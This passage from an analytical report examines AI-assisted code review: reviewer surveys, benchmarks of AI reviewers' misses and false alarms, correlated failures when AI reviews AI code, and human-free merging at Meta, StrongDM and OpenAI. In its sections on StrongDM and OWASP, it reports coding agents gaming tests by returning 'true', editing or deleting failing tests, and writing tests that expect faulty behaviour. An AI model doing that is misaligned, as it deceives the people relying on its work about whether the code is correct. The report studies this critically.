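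The search for repairs counted only fixes by the same author, so it missed repairs by colleagues. Authors opened a fix in the same project within a week after 45.5% of all merges, but most of those fixes may have been unrelated to the merged change. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the data are compatible with two extra repairs for every 100 AI-written PRs.

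The number of PRs has roughly tripled, so even a stable rate of faulty changes would mean about three times as many of them. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they acknowledge that their measures miss production incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that reading less code was harmless.

Results may differ at other companies. This one had many new code repositories, where AI raised output by 44%, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in repositories from before 2022. A company with mostly old code might have less extra code to review, but its reviewers would also find each change harder to judge.

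### What reviewers say has changed

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They don't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the other did the work as an intern there. The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review, compared with a median of 2.6 hours at Google a decade earlier.

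The survey asked people who had reviewed code before AI-assisted programming how their experience had changed. The remaining respondents in each row reported no change.

| Experience | More often, or harder | Less often, or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| A PR was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
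| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The PR lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Pull request descriptions have improved, perhaps because agents always write one, and reviewers reported no overall change in evidence of testing. Interviewees, however, said that descriptions often left out why the author had made the change and that some AI-written tests checked nothing useful.

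One interviewee said that authors were in a rush and "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that authors had become go-betweens, passing the reviewer's comments to an agent that still got the change wrong. A third used to read trusted colleagues' PRs less closely, but now felt obliged to check each one as though an intern had written it, because they could no longer tell how much of it the colleague had written.

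One interviewee also described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke how mail appeared to users in almost all cases. The team noticed this only after merging the change. A reviewer who checked only that the change did what its description said would have missed the defect.

The 47% is good evidence that many reviewers feel they are reading less carefully than they should, but it doesn't measure how many more defects they miss. Respondents had to remember what reviewing was like before AI, and some may blame AI for pressure that has other causes. Only 9% of those invited took part, and developers with complaints may have been more willing to answer. The questions about change went to random subsets of respondents, so only 242 to 317 people answered for each row except the first.

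The interviews may have been more negative than the survey because the researchers chose most interviewees for reviewing an unusually large number of PRs. Interviewees complained that PR authors kept repeating mistakes and ignoring comments, while survey respondents said that both happened less often than before. The burden probably falls heavily on a few experienced people, which a company-wide average would not show.

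Of those surveyed, 71% also said they now concentrate more on design and purpose when reviewing, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already cleared up the small problems, while others said they had no time for anything else. Little is lost if the tools do catch the small problems, but a small mistake can cause a vulnerability as serious as Heartbleed, so a reviewer who reads only for design depends heavily on the tools.

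### Using AI to review didn't make the volume easier to handle

Almost everyone in the survey had some contact with AI review, and 82% had used AI when reviewing. Of the people asked about its effects, 78% reported better reviews and 68% reported faster ones. But Newman and colleagues found that none of their four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than people who didn't.

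AI probably didn't cause the difficulty. One interviewee had built a review agent because reviewing could have filled an eight-hour day, and if overloaded people are more likely to adopt AI, its users will report more trouble even when it helps them. The comparison also included few people without AI experience (only 1% of respondents).

Reviews can also get faster without the workload shrinking. If AI cuts the time for each review by a quarter and the number of PRs doubles, reviewers still have 50% more work. Reviewers spend some of the time saved checking the AI's comments, as 89% of respondents who had dealt with such comments reported doing. The survey gives managers no reason to expect that installing AI review will be enough to reduce the workload, though it doesn't show that AI review is useless.

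### What reviewers found most helpful

Newman and colleagues asked which changes to working practices had helped most, and let each person choose two.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own PR before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it this way | 36% | 26% |
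| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A PR must be ready, for example passing its build, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks PRs above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The most popular practices move work from the reviewer back to the author. This makes sense because an author using an agent can otherwise submit a PR in minutes and leave a reviewer to spend an hour discovering that it doesn't work. One manager asked his team to run a review agent before opening a PR, then ran the same check himself to see whether they had.

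Saving reviewers a little time could shorten the queue a great deal. In the one-reviewer model, cutting the average review time by 16% reduces the reviewer's load from 95% to 80%, and the wait falls from 19 review-times to 4. A check that removes simple mistakes before a PR reaches a person could plausibly save that much time.

These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the practices reduced escaped defects. Self-review also won't reveal that an author has misunderstood the refund rules. If the author explains their intent, a reviewer can compare the stated rule with the real one before reading any code.

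Reviewers gave similar ratings to three ways of managing their own attention: focusing on selected parts of a PR, setting aside more time, and reviewing a narrower area of the code. Reviewing a narrower area has some support from earlier evidence that people give more useful comments on code they have reviewed before. Focusing on selected parts is riskier because it works only if the reviewer can tell where defects are likely to be, and tidy AI-written code has fewer clues.

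Some of the pressure comes from how companies measure their staff. One interviewee mentioned an expectation of merging three PRs a week, and others thought such numbers counted for more in performance reviews than careful reviewing did. He et al. recommend that companies with output targets also set targets for how many PRs people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, so that this doesn't depend on who is busy. A target for thoroughness would be hard to design, because if managers counted comments, for example, a reviewer could ask an AI to write some.

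## AI systems as code reviewers, 2024 to 2026

At the company that set out to double its output, AI systems came to review more pull requests (PRs) than people did. Whether such a shift lets more defects through depends on what AI reviewers catch.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually starts when someone opens a pull request. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), it collects the changed lines, the surrounding code and information about the rest of the project, such as which parts depend on the changed code. A language model then drafts a list of possible problems. The simplest tools do this in a single request to the model. Newer reviewers are agents, which can open more files, search the project and run programs before reporting problems.

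Suppose a pull request changes how an online shop computes discounts. The agent searches for other code that uses the price and finds that the refund code still pays back the full price. To check this, it can write a short program that buys a discounted item, returns it and compares the refund with the amount paid. The tool then drops findings that look weak, ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments beside the relevant lines. Some tools also give a verdict on whether to accept the change.

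AI agents often review code without running it. Yang and colleagues logged reviews by ten models and found that 75% of the steps were reading and searching, while 8% were running code.

Filtering out less important findings can also discard real defects. The standard review instructions in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool ask for important findings only. When Yang and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for a comprehensive list instead, its top five findings included 64% of the known defects, up from 58%, and the number of findings per review rose from about 2.8 to 4.7. The newer Claude Opus 5 already reported about six findings per review and did no better with the new instructions.

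### False alarms and misses

A miss is a defect that the reviewer doesn't report, and a false alarm is a report of a defect that isn't there. If the reviewer accepts or rejects changes, accepting a faulty one is a miss and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. A useful test has to measure both, because a reviewer that rejects every change never misses a defect.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both for three Anthropic models. They used 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed one set of tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the project and run their own tests, but had no internet access. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

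| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

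If 1,000 such changes arrive and 167 are wrong, the usual share for Django changes that pass the first tests, Opus at medium effort rejects 88 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 79. It also rejects about 48 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections are false alarms. The share of accepted changes that are correct rises from 83% to 91%. The false-alarm figure is rough because it rests on two rejections out of 35.

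These changes were hard to judge because tests had already removed the obvious failures. In 32 of the 55 cases, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted the change. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI to review changes before they are accepted. Against their company's interest, they concluded that no setting was a strong gate.

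### c-CRAB and later benchmarks

Most evaluations of AI reviewers start from problems that people have already found. For c-CRAB, Zhang and colleagues turned human review comments on 184 pull requests into 234 automated tests. Each test failed on the original code and passed once someone had addressed the comment. They gave each AI reviewer the pull request, gave its comments to a coding agent, and checked whether the agent's revised code passed the tests.

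| Reviewer | Comments per PR | All tests passed | Tests that run the code passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent (open source) | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

At least one of the four tools dealt with 97 of the 234 comments, or 41.5%. The human score is 100% only because the answers came from human comments.

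A tool can also find the problem and still fail the test. In one PR, a reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed. This was one of the 192 tests, out of 234, that check the text of the code instead of running it. On the other 42, Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments. The tools also raised problems that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. Two researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful.

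A tool can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 PRs that had each introduced a defect someone later fixed. Language models judged 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and had each model criticize and revise its own review, found about a third.

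Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, tests newer models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 popular open-source projects. Human reviewers caught the defect before the merge in half of them and missed it in the other half, where it was fixed later. The table shows how often each model's five top-ranked findings included the defect.

| Model | Caught by a human reviewer | Escaped human review |
|---|---|---|
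| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

Averaged over both halves, the best result rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, released about five months later. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took ten minutes. GPT-5-mini found about a third of the escaped defects here and a similar share of the defects in CR-Bench-v2. The gap between that benchmark's best result and Opus 5's 64.2% is therefore probably due mostly to better models, although the tools around them also differed.

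Opus 5 found a larger share of these defects than the half to two thirds that careful human readers find in experiments. The comparison is loose, because CRBugBench contains only defects that somebody eventually noticed and described. Yang and colleagues also report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. That figure depends on their sample, which they built so that people had caught half of the defects. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half. In a project whose human reviewers catch less than half, the combined figure would be lower.

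CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. It comes mostly from researchers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran the models in GitHub's Copilot tool, so the results are partly Microsoft's figures for its own product.

The researchers reported that the models performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from two large private code repositories than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the defects in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for a fifth of the performance gap. The models may also have seen some of the public projects, and even the later fixes, in their training data.

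The models were less likely to detect defects in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Six of the strongest models opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the defect in only 56.2%. Giving these models more files to read would therefore fix few of their misses.

Reviewers also have to follow a pull request through several rounds of corrections. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that two existing review tools had consistently low detection rates when the evidence for a defect emerged as the discussion went on. The models tested date from about the time of GPT-5.2, so newer ones may do better.

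### Security flaws

The strongest models find most of the known vulnerabilities in difficult systems code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox, OpenSSL and the database SQLite. For most of the changes, the researchers confirmed the vulnerability by running an attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability.

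xAI's Grok 4.6 found 78.1%, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, with no significant difference among the four. The weakest model found 32.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% with the same tools and effort as GPT-6 Sol, so a single model update gained 20 percentage points. On average, the eight models found 73% of memory errors, the class that includes Heartbleed, but only about half of logic errors.

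In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file involved in the vulnerability but described a different problem. One nine-line change to curl, a program that transfers data, left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. All eight models commented on the file, but four described a memory leak and the three OpenAI models described a logic error. A developer who investigates such a comment may find the real flaw or see that the stated problem is harmless and move on.

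The study also tested security tools from two AI companies. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the typical cost.

After the researchers repaired the vulnerabilities, the models still reported at least one problem in 60% to 97% of the changes, depending on the model. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws, but the researchers didn't check, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

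### AI reviewers in open-source projects

Companies that sell AI reviewers have suggested that these tools can handle most pull requests (PRs). Qodo, one such company, reported in 2025 that 80% of PRs received no human comments when teams used AI review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) set out to test such claims using 3,109 PRs by coding agents.

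| Who commented | PRs | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

People may comment on the PRs they want and ignore the rest, so PRs with only automated comments could have been less promising from the start. The lower merge rate therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers did a worse job.

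A merge rate also doesn't measure the share of faulty pull requests that a reviewer catches. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests are faulty. If a reviewer catches all 20 and their authors abandon them, the merge rate is 80%. If another reviewer catches none, the merge rate may be 100%.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that worthless comments had led people to abandon PRs. They checked the comments on the 98 closed PRs that only automated reviewers had commented on, looking for keywords about problems such as crashes, security or performance. In 60% of these PRs, at most 30% of the comments contained one. But a clear comment about a wrong refund might contain none of the keywords, and the researchers didn't analyse merged PRs in the same way, so they can't show that abandoned PRs had worse comments. The most common reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, so the result doesn't apply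 only to language models. The researchers cite stronger evidence of low-value comments from an earlier large study, in which PR authors acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects from before AI reviewers arrived until February 2026. After AI agents began reviewing, the time to a decision fell in two of the three groups of projects, from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in one and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the other. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier language-model reviewers saw no significant change.

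Dividing waiting time by the number of lines makes this hard to interpret. A 100-line PR that waits one day counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 200-line PR with the same wait counts as five. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving agents were often associated with larger changes, so some of the apparent gain in speed may come from longer PRs.

They found no matching improvement in review quality, measured by "review smells", or warning signs in the review process. These include a change of more than 500 lines, a decision that takes over two days and a missing description. Even before AI reviewers arrived, more than 80% of PRs had at least one smell. Only "Review Buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's PRs, clearly became more common. An AI reviewer that a project runs on most PRs will trigger this smell almost automatically,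 whether its comments are good or bad.

Smells therefore can't show whether the reviewers caught fewer defects. More worryingly, in most reviews that an agent started, the agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote that they couldn't reproduce the original problem but that the fix looked reasonable, and the project merged it.

### What people do with AI comments

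An AI reviewer's comments can help people find defects, or distract them from searching for others. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs, most of them concerning maintainability. The developers did 72 reviews, some without help, some with comments from ChatGPT running GPT-4, and some with comments that named every planted problem. The researchers had written this last set of comments themselves but said it came from an AI.

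Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised. They mostly commented on the places the AI comments pointed to, whereas developers without help looked in more varied places. With ChatGPT's comments, they reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. Neither kind of AI comment saved time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Their confidence in their reviews didn't change either.

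The effect of this narrowing depends on how many defects the AI finds. Suppose a change has ten defects and a person reviewing alone finds six. If an AI flags three and the person checks only those, the review catches three. If it flags seven, the review catches seven, although the person could have found about two more by searching the rest of the change. Tufano and colleagues found no significant drop in the number of serious problems reviewers found, but they tested a model far weaker than today's on programs of at most 528 lines.

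Google ran a larger experiment on its own tool, AutoCommenter, which points out code that departs from Google's coding practices. In July 2023 the company gave the tool to a random half of its developers. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in how long reviews lasted, how much time developers actively spent on them or how many rounds they took. Developers with the tool wrote code slightly faster. Google didn't report the effect on defects.

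Developers may like AI comments even when the comments save no time. According to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar mostly preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking the AI questions as they read. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, among the questions that still need controlled studies. Repeating Tufano's experiment with a 2026 model would be a good first study.

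### When an AI reviews AI-written code

In the LeadDev survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, Kerner reports. That could mean the same model continuing the same session, or a fresh session that sees only the finished change. CodeRabbit sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code. Most of these organizations also have people review the code, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But only 22% said their organizations track escaped defects, so many would struggle to tell whether the arrangement works.

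A second reviewer adds less when it misses the same errors as the first, and AI reviewers miss many of the same errors. In the study of 265 vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Sol missed 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 117. Both missed 59 of the same vulnerabilities, compared with about 28 expected if their misses were independent, a correlation of roughly 0.56.

Models from different companies also miss many of the same vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 all missed the same 27, compared with the three or four expected if their misses were independent. All eight models missed the same 23, though even one such miss would be unlikely if their misses were independent. This doesn't prove that the models share a flaw in their training, because some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, and Yang, Yang and colleagues add that their scoring may have been too strict in some cases.

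Shared training data could still be part of the problem. Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the description of each Django issue and asked it to write the official repair. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that weren't in the description. In reviews where memory of the official repair seemed to influence the verdict, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder changes might explain this difference, but an author and a reviewer that have learned the same public code could also make the same mistake.

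Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because they receive the same misleading information. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment gave the intended behavior of a condition, but the code did something else. Every model that Yang and colleagues examined on this task approved the condition.

There is less evidence that a model is more lenient with its own code. Earlier research cited by Shen and colleagues found that models grading written answers tend to favour their own. In the vulnerability study, Opus 5.5 was both a reviewer and the judge of all the reviews. Its judgements of its own reviews differed from those of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only seven of 265 cases, four in its favour and three against. However, both judges come from Anthropic, and they had a reference answer to compare with, which leaves less room for favouritism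 than an ordinary review. None of these studies tested for favouritism directly by having several models write code and then review both their own work and one another's.

Defenders of AI review of AI-written code reply that a team can restore some independence by changing the model, the instructions or the kind of check. Using several models helps if someone reads everything they report. Grok 4.6 alone found 207 of the 265 vulnerabilities, and adding GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 raised the total to 238, but together the three produced about ten findings per change. In CRBugBench, where an agent merged three reviews into one ranked list, using three different models did no better than using one model three times. The top five findings included 57% of the defects with one review by GPT-5.6 Sol, 61% with three reviews by that model and 60% with three different models.

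Changing the review procedure can help even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's Defending Code, running Opus 5.5, found six vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed in ordinary reviews. Each of the six was in a report with more than a dozen findings, all of which a developer would have had to read through.

Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the author's description. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on some of them. It found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried, a defect other models missed. But the value of this evidence depends on the choice of test. Opus 5.5 could run tests on the Django changes and still accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. For example, if the reviewer takes a misunderstood refund rule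 from the PR description, its test will check for the same wrong amount. Comparing the result with refunds the shop has already paid correctly would expose the mistake.

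## Merging without a human reviewer, 2025 to 2026

AI and human reviewers both miss many defects. Some companies now let AI systems accept changes that no person has read. Meta allows this for changes that seem unlikely to cause problems. A team at OpenAI has made human review optional, and the security company StrongDM forbids the people on its AI team to review code.

### How Meta's RADAR selects changes

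Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its developers and their coding agents were producing code faster than colleagues could read it. According to Adams and colleagues, RADAR first sorts each change by who or what wrote it. Some changes come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many files, such as replacing an outdated function. Others come from RACER, a Meta coding agent that follows written instructions called runbooks for jobs like removing unused code.

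| Source of the change | AI review of each change | Risk limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No | None | Meta has approved the codemod itself |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Yes | Usually the safest 20% | Meta has vetted its setup |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks with a strong record | No production incidents in the past 60 days, few reverts or rejections, a daily cap |
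| Person | Yes | Safest 5% by default | The author has an eligible job and belongs to a team that takes turns responding to failures |

RADAR excludes changes to open-source code, code that needs additional reviews and code that falls under American controls on financial reporting. People must still review these changes. For changes written by people, RADAR also excludes drafts, anything a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that touch certain files or contain certain phrases.

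The risk limits in the table are based on scores from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident. A limit of 20% means only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores can go through. Organizations within Meta can set their own limits, and at least one effectively skips the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and sorts each edit into a category. It can accept a change only if it reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and places every edit in a safe category, such as formatting, comments, added logging or the removal of unused code. The change goes to a person if it has a suspected defect, a security flaw or a high complexity score. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that score 8 turn out to be faulty, so a score of 8 can't be read as an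 80% chance that the change is correct.

Automated tests provide another check. RADAR also caps each runbook at 10 to 2,000 changes a day, depending on the runbook's record. Approved automated changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

If a change written by a person passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to cancel that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

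### Why RADAR's incident rate is so low

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 in a day. Teams reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

These figures show that a large company can merge many changes this way without an obvious rise in failures. They don't show that AI review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles only changes that Meta already considers low-risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 10,000 changes and 100 of them cause an incident.

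| | Changes | Changes that cause an incident | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

Before any review, the flagged tenth of changes has 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest. If Meta gave the unflagged changes to an AI reviewer that approved everything, and the flagged ones to its best engineers, the changes the AI approved could still have the lower incident rate.

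Sorting could even account for the whole fiftyfold difference. If only 2 of the 100 changes that cause incidents were in the safest half, that half's incident rate would be 1/49 of the other half's. Adams and colleagues don't report how many incidents come from the safest half, so the AI reviewer may be catching many defects or hardly any. The smaller gap in reverts also fits the sorting explanation, since Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents.

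The rates may also look better than they should because Meta divided by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Unmerged changes can't cause incidents. If none of those 204,000 were merged another way later, and Meta counted only merged changes in the comparison group, RADAR's corrected revert rate would be about half the comparison group's, and its corrected incident rate about 1/31.

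Meta's best evidence that it lost little by dropping human review is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident involving a RADAR-reviewed change and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. They judged with hindsight, and the paper omits the number of incidents, which affects how strong the evidence is. If human reviewers normally catch half of such defects, the chance that they would miss two out of two is 25%, but the chance that they would miss ten out of ten is only 0.1%.

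Meta also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't make merging less safe, but they give incident and revert rates only for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after Meta loosened the limit. Meta could test the effect of human review directly by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

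The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. If the researchers meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 77%. The reported 35% cut in review time is possible, but simple changes may have moved faster than others before RADAR existed, so RADAR may not account for the whole difference.

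### Software that nobody reads

In July 2025 three people at StrongDM started an AI team that would write no code by hand. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team also forbids people to review code. People still specify what the software should do and correct the system as a whole. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve.

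This way of working has become known as a "dark factory", after factories where robots work without lights because they don't need to see. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) traces the term to Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI-assisted programming. Willison (2026), who blogs about software, saw a demonstration by the StrongDM team before the team published its account. This is some outside evidence that the team works as it describes, though a demonstration can't show how many defects the process misses.

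StrongDM found that ordinary tests weren't enough. Its agents sometimes passed a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a complete task from the user's point of view, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges whether each attempt at a scenario would satisfy the user:

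satisfaction = attempts that would probably satisfy the user / all attempts observed

StrongDM built imitations of six outside services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs, to run scenarios safely. Agents can make thousands of attempts an hour on these imitations and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

Running the scenarios many times can reveal quite rare failures. If n independent attempts all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 successes suggest a rate below 0.1%. This estimate applies only to situations like those in the scenarios. If none of an online shop's scenarios involves a gift card, 3,000 successes are no evidence that refunds to gift cards work. An imitation of a service can also behave differently from the real one. And if agents keep revising the code until the scenarios pass, the code may come to fit those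 scenarios better than it fits real use, even if the agents never see them.

OpenAI's experiment was larger, but its rules were less strict. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had its Codex agent write everything, including tests and documentation. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers had directed the work, and the team later grew to seven.

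The team could not have read all million lines carefully. That would take 5,000 hours at 200 lines an hour, and three people working full time for five months have about 2,600 between them. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents, revised the code until all the reviewing agents approved it, and often merged the result itself.

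The team gave Codex a separate running copy of the product for each change, so it could operate the product through a browser and inspect its logs. When given a bug report, Codex could record a video of the failure, fix it and record another video of the fixed version. Automatic checks enforced rules about which parts of the program could depend on others. The engineers set the priorities, wrote the criteria for success and checked the outcomes.

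Agents copied poor patterns from existing code, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning them up. The team replaced this manual cleanup with background agents that look for such patterns and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Neither StrongDM nor OpenAI published a count of escaped defects or production incidents. Lopopolo writes that the product "breaks, and gets fixed", but it was a test version with hundreds of users, mainly inside OpenAI. Lopopolo warns that the method depends on how the team built this repository, and that nobody yet knows how well such code will stay coherent over several years. Both companies could benefit from a favourable account, since OpenAI sells Codex and StrongDM recommends its AI team's tools to others.

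### Tests, staged release and rollback in place of reading

An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for a human reviewer. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting the failing ones or by writing tests that expect the faulty behaviour. Test scenarios that the agent can't edit prevent this tampering, but they don't help if they contain the same mistake as the agent's instructions.

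Automatic checks can replace some parts of human review more easily than others. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) used AI agents to turn one open-source team's past review comments into 57 checks, then applied them to about 500 merged pull requests. The agents found about 700 problems. Human reviewers had raised 43% of those that required judgement but only 5% of those that a script or code scanner could detect. Software can clearly take over checking for the second kind. The 43% is probably too high, because Cate derived the checks from the reviewers' own comments.

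Most of the problems that reviewers missed had no visible consequences. Of the 345 that Cate could trace, 20 were followed by a fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected from other new code in the same pull requests. This suggests the team would have few extra defects if it stopped looking for such problems by hand. But Cate had at most six weeks of later history for each pull request. The checks also covered what these reviewers usually comment on, so they may have left out the defects that reviewers find hardest to see.

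Staged release limits the harm from defects that every earlier check has missed. Meta, like Google, releases new versions this way and rolls back to the old one if something goes wrong. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and 0.5% of checkouts normally fail, but a faulty change raises this to 2%. Its engineers might need about 1,000 orders on the new version, with 20 failures instead of the usual 5, to be confident that something was wrong.

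| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Time until 1,000 orders | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| Failed checkouts by then | 20 | 20 |
| Further failures if rollback takes half an hour | 100 | 1 |

The engineers see the same number of failures before they notice the problem, but the small release does much less damage while they respond. It also takes ten hours, and a team that merges 40 changes a day will have about 17 more ready by then. If the team releases those together and failures rise, the engineers can't tell from the rise alone which change caused it, and a rollback will remove all 17.

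Monitoring and rollback also work only for failures that people can see and undo. Servers with the Heartbleed defect leaked memory to attackers without crashing or reporting an error, so a staged release would probably have looked normal. Restoring the old version would not have recovered the data. The same is true if a program sends customers' addresses to the wrong company. For changes that could cause this kind of harm, a check before the merge is much more useful than a fast rollback.

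### What the wait for a reviewer provided

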